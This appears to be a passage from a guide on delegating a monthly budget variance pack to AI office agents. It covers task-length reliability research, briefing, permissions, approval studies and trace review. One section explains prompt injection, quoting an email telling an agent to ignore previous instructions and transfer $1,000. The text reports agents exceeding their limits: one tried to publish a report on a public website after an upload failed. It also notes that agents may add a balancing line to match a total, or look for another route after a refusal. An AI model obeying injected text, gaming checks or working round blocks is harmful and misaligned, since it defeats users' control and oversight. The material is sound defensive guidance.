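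The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a workbook. An agent that writes one program for all twelve ledgers will either subtract the budget correctly everywhere or get it wrong everywhere. The 400 figures then depend on a few steps, such as reading the files, matching the account codes and choosing the budget. More packs will be entirely right than the formula predicts, and the faulty ones will tend to contain many wrong figures.

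The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. When a program crashes, the agent usually reads the error message and tries again, so the formula overstates the risk from technical errors. It is more accurate for mistakes that produce no error message, such as using last year's budget.

### METR's time horizons

In the paper that accompanied METR's post, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured task length in human time instead of steps. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80 percent of the time.

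AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, discusses Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can keep running. The 80 percent horizon is more useful to someone who has to deliver a set of documents, because a 50 percent chance of success is too low to rely on. For the same model on METR's original tasks, the 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes.

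This drop is much steeper than the simplest model predicts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the sⁿ formula with minutes as steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50 percent horizon. Setting success to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80 percent horizon of 0.32 × h. The 90 percent horizon is 0.15 × h, and the 99 percent horizon is about 0.014 × h. Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so the formula gives an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 × h.

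Ord had presented the constant failure rate as a baseline and called his results only suggestive. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord changed his mind in February 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. On this view, many agents fail early, and those that get past the start fail at a lower rate after that.

Differences between tasks could produce the same figures. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 24 hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and one hour on the other half, and that its failure rate is constant within each task. Averaged over all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about 3 hours and 25 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. Nearly all the short tasks it fails are unsuitable ones, and nearly all the long tasks it completes are suitable ones.

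Zhao proves a general version of this point. When the 80 percent horizon on a curve of the type METR uses is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the failure rate could be falling, constant or rising during a task. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so its curve can't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail once it has been working for a while.

The analyst therefore needs to know more about a task than its length. An agent may be well suited to adding up twelve ledgers, which may take her a whole day, but badly suited to explaining one department's overspend, even if that may take her only 20 minutes.

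### METR's latest readings

As models improved, METR's measurements became less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this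 length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The report is third-hand, so the week is best treated as a rough figure. METR's headline horizons also normally give the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, so the tasks Astra completes reliably are probably much shorter.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Lee describes them as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

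In the variance pack, reconciling ledgers is close to programming, while deciding which variances a manager needs to hear about takes judgement. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on OmegaUse-OfficeVal also fell as tasks got longer, so longer office tasks are probably riskier too. But METR's time horizons for software don't carry over to office work, so a one-week horizon is no reason to expect a good two-day variance pack.

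### OpenAI's figures for its own researchers

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents completed, on their own, research tasks that the company's staff had actually given them. In October, they completed 46 percent of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

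OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those may well include the work that is hardest to check, so the published rates might not hold for all tasks. The same report found that, over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI has since updated its method, so figures from the two reports may not be directly comparable.

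Better agents may explain only part of the rise since March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT. If researchers learned which jobs agents handle well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

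The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 percent of those that involved starting the training and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT also reports 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building environments in which to train and test models. Success rates also differed across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

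These figures also allow a rough check of the constant-failure-rate model. Under that model, an agent that completes 46 percent of three-hour tasks should complete 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46) of tasks twice as long. OpenAI reports a higher rate, 35 percent, for tasks of four to eight hours. The long tasks that researchers delegate may be easier per hour than the short ones, or the agents may repair some of their mistakes.

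Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had the same success rate on tasks of four hours. Naam raised the 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, so it depends partly on his assumptions. The two measures also count time differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the system might be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

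None of this is office work, and the users are among the most experienced in the world. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. The analyst has no comparable record of her own, but she could start one by noting how long each task she delegates would have taken her and whether she had to step in.

### Doing the same task again

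A variance pack is due every month, so the agent has to succeed repeatedly. If it gets the pack right 90 percent of the time and each month is independent of the others, it has a 43 percent chance of getting eight in a row right and a 28 percent chance of getting a full year right.

Researchers call the success rate on a single attempt *pass@1* and the rate on all of k attempts *pass^k*. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early example from τ-bench, a 2024 test whose tasks include customer service for a shop. GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, succeeded 61 percent of the time on a single attempt but completed only 25 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, the rate for all eight would have been about 2 percent. The model evidently succeeded on some tasks almost every time and kept failing others.

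The same thing happens in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that a model's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Running a failed pack again is therefore unlikely to help unless the analyst also changes the brief or the files. Two runs that agree are also weak evidence that both are right, since an ambiguous column heading can mislead the agent the same way each time.

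Repeated runs also give some evidence about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, the 50 percent horizon for succeeding on all four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding on a single run. With a constant failure rate, the horizon would be four times shorter, even with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In Zhao's own analysis, no set of METR's runs gave clear evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For five leading models on the original tasks, the runs pointed to rising rates.

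The second finding is less certain. It depends on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, and it disappears on the newer task set when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. It might also mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. Still, the analyst has no good reason to trust the last hour of a run more than the first.

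### Repeated runs on professional work

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark has 480 tasks, divided equally between banking, consulting and law. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass@1 at 24.0 percent, equivalent to about 115 tasks (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026).

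A pass@1 score of 24 percent doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same 115 tasks next time. If it would, a bank could identify those tasks and delegate them. If the agent instead had a 24 percent chance on every task, it would almost never complete any given task eight times in a row, and the bank couldn't rely on it for any of them.

A newer result comes closer to the analyst's work. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it added to ChatGPT Work on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5 percent of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The test asks for figures, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport, that the model has to find in real spreadsheets and reports.

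For the other 37.5 percent of questions, at least one of the five answers was wrong. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate on a single attempt must have been between 62.5 and 91 percent. The low end applies if the agent always got a given question right or always got it wrong, and the high end applies if all questions were equally hard. In either case, an analyst who asked each question once would get some wrong figures and have no sign of which ones they were.

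*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistency in outcomes, methods and costs, all of which matter. Suppose the agent books a training subscription under Software in March and under Training in April. Either choice may be defensible, but the April pack will show a fall in software spending that never happened, and checking each month by itself would miss it.

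*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated tests before a firm relies on an agent, with more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. It also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing the scores. The analyst could extend her trial from one closed month to three and run the agent three times on each. The repeated runs would show her how much the results vary by chance, and she could then judge how much of the difference between months comes from the ledgers.

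Small trials can't establish high reliability, however. An agent with a true pass rate of 37 percent would get three out of three months right about one time in 20. After eight successes out of eight, the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 69 percent.

### Cutting the variance pack into parts

The analyst can improve her odds by giving the agent one part of the pack at a time and checking each part before the next begins. The most useful places to divide the pack are where she can check the result against something independent of the agent's work. Often this is a *control total*, a sum or count, known from another source, that a correct result must match.

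| Part | What the agent returns | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the ledgers | One table of all postings | Line counts and spending totals match the accounting system for all twelve departments |
| Match the account codes | A list of codes with their budget lines | Every code appears once, and new or changed codes are in the right place |
| Load the budget | A table of budgets by department | The total matches the approved budget |
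| Calculate the variances | The workbook | The departments' variances add up to total spending minus total budget |
| Explain the large variances | A list of reasons with their sources | Each reason is true |
| Write the memo and deck | Two documents | Their figures match the checked workbook |

Suppose the agent gets each of the six parts right 90 percent of the time. With no checks along the way, the whole pack is right 53 percent of the time, whether she sends one request or six. Now suppose her checks catch every error and she sends each faulty part back once. If the second attempt were independent of the first, each part would end up right 99 percent of the time and the pack 94 percent of the time. But METR's repeated runs suggest that second attempts often fail in the same way. If only half of them succeed, the pack ends up right 74 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, she knows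 which part is still wrong and can fix it herself.

Checks like these don't catch every error. If the agent moves a $6,000 invoice from Travel to Training within the same department, the department's total stays the same, so she should read the new and changed account codes separately. The overall budget will also still match the approved total if the agent swaps two departments' budgets, so she should compare the departmental figures too.

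Each part should start from the files she has checked, and the agent should save its result as a new file. This keeps later steps from altering figures she has approved and limits the damage agents can do by repeatedly editing the same document. Shorter runs also leave less for the harness to summarise, so the summary is less likely to omit the exception in an instruction about the relocation cost.

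Each split takes some of the analyst's time, because she has to be there when a part comes back. The ledgers, the budget and the variances are good places to stop, since comparing a few totals takes minutes. Splitting the deck into ten requests would interrupt her ten times without giving her a new source to check against. The explanations take the longest to verify, because she may have to ask a department head about each one.

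## Briefing the agent and limiting what it can touch

An agent starting on the variance pack has only the brief, the attached files and whatever accounts it can search. It lacks the background people get from budget meetings, such as which of two budget files the finance director considers binding. Before the run, the analyst has to decide what to tell the agent and what to let it open, change or send.

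### A weak brief and a strong one

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, divide the information in a task into four kinds. The *goal* is what to deliver and what counts as finished. *Constraints* are rules and thresholds, *inputs* are the data and where to find them, and *context* is the background that insiders take for granted. A request can sound complete and still leave gaps in all four. Suppose the analyst writes:

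> Please prepare the October variance pack from the attached ledgers and budgets. I need a workbook, some slides and a short memo. Flag anything significant.

A colleague who made last month's pack could work from this brief. The agent would probably return three tidy files, but it would have had to guess who will read the pack, which budget to use, what "significant" means and how to treat the relocation cost in Facilities.

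A stronger brief might read as follows (all names and figures are invented):

> **The finance director will use this pack** to decide which departments must cut spending before year end. She knows the departments but not the account codes. **The folder "Sources"** holds twelve October ledgers, the budget approved in January, the account list, our slide template and my notes. Do not change anything in it. If sources disagree, follow the ledgers on spending, the January budget on budget figures and my notes on reasons. Ignore the June budget revision, even if another file refers to it. **Return** an Excel workbook with working formulas, a ten-slide PowerPoint deck on our template and a Word memo of at most two pages, all saved in the folder "Output". **Calculate variance** as spending minus budget, so that an overspend is positive, and explain every variance above 10 percent of budget. Include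 the $48,000 relocation cost in Facilities in October's variance but not in the year-end forecast. **The work is finished when** the workbook covers all 60,000 ledger lines, total spending is $3,482,150, every figure in the deck and memo matches the workbook, and every explanation cites the file it came from. If no file gives a reason, write "reason not known". **Ask me** if a ledger is missing or won't open, if an account code has no budget line, or if two sources disagree and I haven't said which to follow. Decide layout and wording yourself. **Also return** a list of every assumption you made, with the cells it affects, and anything you could not do.

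| Part of the brief | Fault that it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Purpose and reader | Slides full of account codes that the director can't interpret |
| Sources | Variances measured against the June revision |
| Files to return | A workbook of pasted numbers that nobody can trace |
| Do not change | A "corrected" ledger that no longer matches the accounting system |
| Rules | Overspends with a minus sign, or a forecast that repeats the relocation cost |
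| Finished means | A skipped ledger, a slide that contradicts the workbook, an invented reason |
| Ask me | A new account code that ends up under Travel |
| Also return | A choice that the analyst first hears about from the director |

The acceptance criteria work best if the agent can test them itself, as it can with a line count or a total. But an agent given the right total could also match it by adding a balancing line. The analyst might therefore give the agent the overall figure and keep the twelve departmental totals for her own check.

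An agent may not follow even a good brief. Ignored instructions were the most common reason for several models' losses on GDPval. To counter this, Patwardhan and colleagues used a general prompt that required GPT-5 to summarise the request before submitting and match it to the part of the deliverable that fulfilled it. The model also had to open every file and mention any part of the task it couldn't do. The analyst can add the same steps to the end of her brief.

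If she saves the rules as folder instructions in Claude Cowork, she should keep a master copy elsewhere, because Claude can update them on its own during a session, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Cloud sessions also start with what Claude remembers from her earlier chats, which might include last month's exceptions. She can turn memory off for a task, but only before she sends the first message.

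### What missing information does to the result

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of a thin brief by cutting GDPval's requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work as worse with the short requests, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context. Much of the missing information was about how to use the files, and the model could in principle have discovered some of it by reading them. The experiment covered only GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

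Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, instead deleted one or two specific facts from the requests for 100 tasks that leading models of late 2025 could complete with the full request. They gave every model three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed all 100 tasks at least once with the full requests. With the incomplete requests it completed 47, and the other four models completed between 39 and 46.

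An ordinary gap in a brief should do less harm than this, because Pu and colleagues deliberately chose requests so that agents had failed on half of them in every trial run. In another 20, the agents had reliably inferred what was missing. The variance pack has both kinds of gap. The agent can read the year from the ledgers if the analyst forgets to write it, but if the folder contains two budgets and she forgets to say which applies, it can only find out by asking.

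A vague instruction can do more harm than a missing one. In some versions, Pu and colleagues replaced a fact with a phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" instead of deleting it. Agents often responded to the vague phrase with a confident wrong assumption, whereas they sometimes noticed when the fact was missing entirely. Telling an agent to "flag anything significant" may therefore be worse than giving it no threshold.

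### Whether the agent will ask

Agents recover much of the lost performance when they can ask questions. When Pu and colleagues let the models question a simulated user, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 78 of the 100 tasks instead of 47. But on office tasks in a simulated company, no model gained more than about seven percentage points.

The models also differed greatly in how often they asked. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79 percent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from the same simulated company and found 52 percent for GPT-5.2, 23 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. How often a model asks apparently depends heavily on the selection of tasks and the set-up. Newer models may differ again, so the analyst can't rely on hers to ask.

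Gulati and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, also measured when an answer still helps. They withheld a fact from the request and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks of 6 to 20 actions:

| When the agent got the missing fact | Fact about the goal | Fact about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
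| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing, but it may find the right file by exploring before anyone tells it which to use. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs. Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their programming results contradict this. In the programming tasks, giving the agent a fact about the goal 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. It is safer to conclude that early answers help more, especially answers about the goal.

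The models they tested asked questions too late for that. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43 percent of the way through a run, and Sonnet 4.5's came halfway through. The first 10 percent of a 40-minute run lasts four minutes, so the analyst can ask the agent for questions and a plan before it does any other work, and stay at her desk until she has answered.

The wording of the brief affects how much an agent asks. In one version, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and that it should not guess. In another, they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs with the first version and 124 with the second. The questions raised its average score for partial progress by about 26 percentage points with the first version and 17 with the second. The analyst's list of reasons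 to ask is a compromise between the two, because it covers budgets and account codes but not fonts.

### Copies, folders and permissions

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* divides an agent's tools into *read tools*, which can open a file or an inbox, and *write tools*, which can delete a file, run a command or create a calendar invitation. The possible harm depends on what the agent can see and what it may do. For the variance pack, the agent needs to read about sixteen files and write three new ones, so the analyst can refuse nearly all other access.

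She starts by copying the ledgers, the January budget, the account list, the template and her notes into a new folder. She gives the agent access to this folder, not the whole finance drive. She leaves out the June revision, which is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore it. If the agent damages a ledger, she replaces it from the original.

Anthropic advises users to avoid giving Claude access to local files with sensitive information, such as financial documents. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* likewise tells the college's users to keep financial records out of the folders they share with Claude. Taken literally, this advice rules out the variance pack, although OpenAI recommends a budget variance as a first task for its own agent. The analyst should at least find out whether her employer allows her to share the files, because Claude now uses cloud sessions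 on Anthropic's servers to process the local files it opens. She can also delete columns that the pack doesn't need, such as bank details and employees' names, without changing the departmental totals.

The makers offer different controls for the rest:

| Precaution | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the files | Only folders that the user connects | Any cloud file that the user's own account can open | In the default desktop mode, one workspace; it asks before going outside |
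| Read-only connections | The user can block individual tools | Microsoft's user guide describes no such setting | Administrators can allow only read actions in apps that support this |
| Sending and sharing | The user can set a tool to "Always ask" | Asks before sending or posting, unless the user has chosen "Always allow" | App permissions set when it asks |
| Deletion | Asks before deleting a file permanently | Can't delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint | Administrators can switch off write actions in apps that support this |

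The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* and from OpenAI's description of its desktop permission modes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that these permissions don't change a person's access in the connected system. So if the analyst's login can post entries to the accounting system, a separate read-only login prevents this more reliably than a setting in ChatGPT.

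Claude Cowork also has three modes for actions through connectors. In Manual mode, Claude asks before using any tool that the user hasn't already approved. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces most of these questions, though Anthropic says it can miss risky actions. Skip mode checks almost nothing. Auto is becoming the default for individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans start in Manual. A tool set to "Always allow" usually bypasses the automated check too, so that option is best used sparingly.

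Computer Use, which lets the agent control the screen, bypasses several of these limits. Anthropic warns that it can reach files outside the connected folders and that the protection against deletion doesn't cover it. The variance pack doesn't need Computer Use, so she should leave it off.

The agent doesn't need to send anything to prepare the pack, either. If the analyst wants a covering email, the agent can draft it and she can send it herself. Approval has to come before the action, because stopping an agent afterwards may be too late. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, written for a competing work agent, tells users to treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system, even if they press stop. Companies that build their own agents in ChatGPT can also restrict the details of an action, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. A finance department could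 presumably use this to let an agent email only the department's own staff.

A spending limit caps the cost of accidents, such as an agent retrying a damaged file all night. OpenAI lets administrators of its Enterprise and Edu plans set limits for the whole organisation, a group or one person. Someone who needs more can request extra credits and describe the project.

### Instructions hidden in source material

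A model reads the brief and the files as one text, so it has to distinguish its user's instructions from the rest. An attacker can exploit this with a *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in a document, email or web page in the hope that an agent will follow them. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000. The injected text can be invisible to people, for instance if it is white on a white page.

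According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if the agent can both read material from outside the user's trusted sources and take an action that harms the user. If the analyst's folder contains only ledgers that her colleagues keep, an outsider has few ways to get a message into it. If she adds a folder of suppliers' invoices and the agent can send email, an instruction in an invoice could make it send the ledgers to a stranger. The same instruction would have much less effect if the agent couldn't send or share anything.

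Limiting the agent's access doesn't remove every danger, because the files it is given can contain harmful instructions. A hidden line in an invoice might lead the agent to book the cost to another department, which requires only permission to write the workbook. Only a check of the figures would reveal the wrong booking.

Anthropic trains Claude to recognise injected instructions and scans outside content for them before the model acts on it. It still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero", without giving a figure. It also warns that the setting for restricting Claude's network access doesn't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors. An analyst who wants to keep the agent off the web has to restrict these separately.

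Agents that start automatically are more exposed to outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a task can begin whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. An outsider who knows the email address can therefore start a run and supply some of the text the agent reads, possibly when no one is watching. Such a task should need approval for every write action.

### The model and the harness

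The analyst also has to choose a model and a product before the run. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, in 53,100 runs between 7 and 20 November 2026. The tasks were based on requests people had made to personal assistants, such as finding a restaurant that suits every guest. A typical workspace contained 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. A run passed only if it met every criterion for correctness and safety.

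The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8 percent for GPT-6 Luna to 62.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent across harnesses. The model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation between combinations of model and harness, and the harness for 0.4 percent. The rest came from particular pairings and chance.

These shares depend on which models are compared, and Koc and colleagues included some very weak ones. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6 percent and the harness's rose to 16.5 percent. Some pairings of model and harness were also much worse than others. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.0 percent of runs in the harness OpenClaw and 53.2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Someone who has already chosen a leading model therefore still has reason to compare products.

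Other tests have found larger harness effects. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports large differences between harnesses running the same model on command-line tasks. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on financial models was twice as high in Codex as in ChatGPT. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which commercial models did best in their own makers' software. ShellBench only partly supports this. OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code, but Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Hermes than in Claude Code.

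Safety also depended mostly on the model. The agent broke at least one safety criterion in 15.7 percent of all runs, for example by disclosing a private calendar entry. The model accounted for 75.5 percent of the variation in these failures and the harness for 4.7 percent. Koc and colleagues ran each harness with its default tools, so they didn't test whether tighter permissions would have helped. Tighter permissions would have done little in the task closest to the analyst's work, a reconciliation of freight bills. The agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3 percent of attempts at that task, and it needed no special access to make the recommendation.

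The results are a weak guide to how an agent would handle the variance pack. The tasks were personal, most runs took only a few minutes, and none of the three office products was tested, although Claude Code and Codex are closely related to two of them. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which had the highest average by a hundredth of a point. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks and was also one of the leading models tested. It agreed with human graders on 89.9 percent of the criteria they checked.

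One task relevant to the brief asked the agent to choose a dinner venue and name the files that determined the choice. The agent picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because it didn't name the required files. If the analyst wants a source for every explanation, she should expect to remind the agent.

### What tight settings cost

Every approval request interrupts the analyst, and people tend to read requests less carefully when they see many of them. In Manual mode, an agent that makes 40 calls to a connected accounting system might stop 40 times. If she is at lunch when the second request appears, the run waits. Anthropic warns that a scheduled task may finish without using a tool that needs approval. An overnight pack could then lack a corrected ledger that the agent had no permission to fetch.

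Automated checks reduce interruptions, but according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, Auto mode uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes. Requiring approval for a single tool can give a false sense of control, since Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking.

Limits on reading have a less obvious drawback, because they remove context. The reason for the Facilities overspend may be in an email from the department head, and an agent without access to the mailbox will not find it. The analyst can save the three relevant emails in the source folder instead of connecting her whole mailbox. This gives the agent the explanation and keeps out emails from strangers.

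The least disruptive limits block only what the agent doesn't need for the job. An agent that only reads ledgers and writes three files can work in a copied folder, with no email connection and the delete tool blocked, without being interrupted. It can work inside that folder without asking permission for each step, so the analyst can save her attention for questions about the budget and for the rare request to delete, send or share something. In this job, such a request would be a sign that the run has gone wrong.

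## Supervising the agent while it works

Once the agent has started on the variance pack, the analyst can approve each consequential action before it happens, review the work at planned milestones, or review it only at the end. Her choice determines which faults she could catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step.

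| Way of supervising | What she can catch | What she will probably miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An email about to go to the wrong person | The wrong budget, or a cost under the wrong account code | Many interruptions, and less attention to each one |
| Review at milestones | A misread instruction or a missing ledger, before other work depends on it | Faults that the agent introduces after the last stop | The agent waits until she is free |
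| Look only at the end | Faults that show in the files | Early choices that left no visible mark | No interruptions, but one early mistake can spoil the whole pack |

### Approving each action

Requiring approval protects the analyst only if she reads the requests, and people who use coding agents often don't. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

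Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would still have let 110 through. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval, but he points to the 11 percent that it missed and wants more independent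 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted actions, the model about 54 percent and the group with rules about 40 percent.

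The experiments probably had different results because their requests differed. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, more than a third of which they should have refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. An analyst who has already blocked email and deletion will see few requests, so she is more likely to read each one properly.

Rules set in advance did badly because people put off most of the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Choosing "never" for anything the pack doesn't need gives the analyst more protection.

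Requests can also be too unclear to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information, for example the name of a script but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or short of time. After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, so the analyst should say why she refused and what the agent should do instead.

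She still needs to make the agent stop before it sends anything outside the folder, because long-running agents acted outside their instructions several times in 2026. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the automatic check blocked it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

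Neither approval requests nor Anthropic's automatic check protects against most accounting errors. The automatic check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it wouldn't catch an agent subtracting the wrong budget.

### What people miss in the trace

If the analyst approves little during the run, she can read the trace afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 participants. The participants were employees of a large technology firm who already knew how to use agents. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, a research interface that shows the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots.

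In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve actions. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors:

| Task | Attempts that person and agent got wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

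The aquarium task is the closest to calculating a budget variance, because it requires several prices and some arithmetic. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

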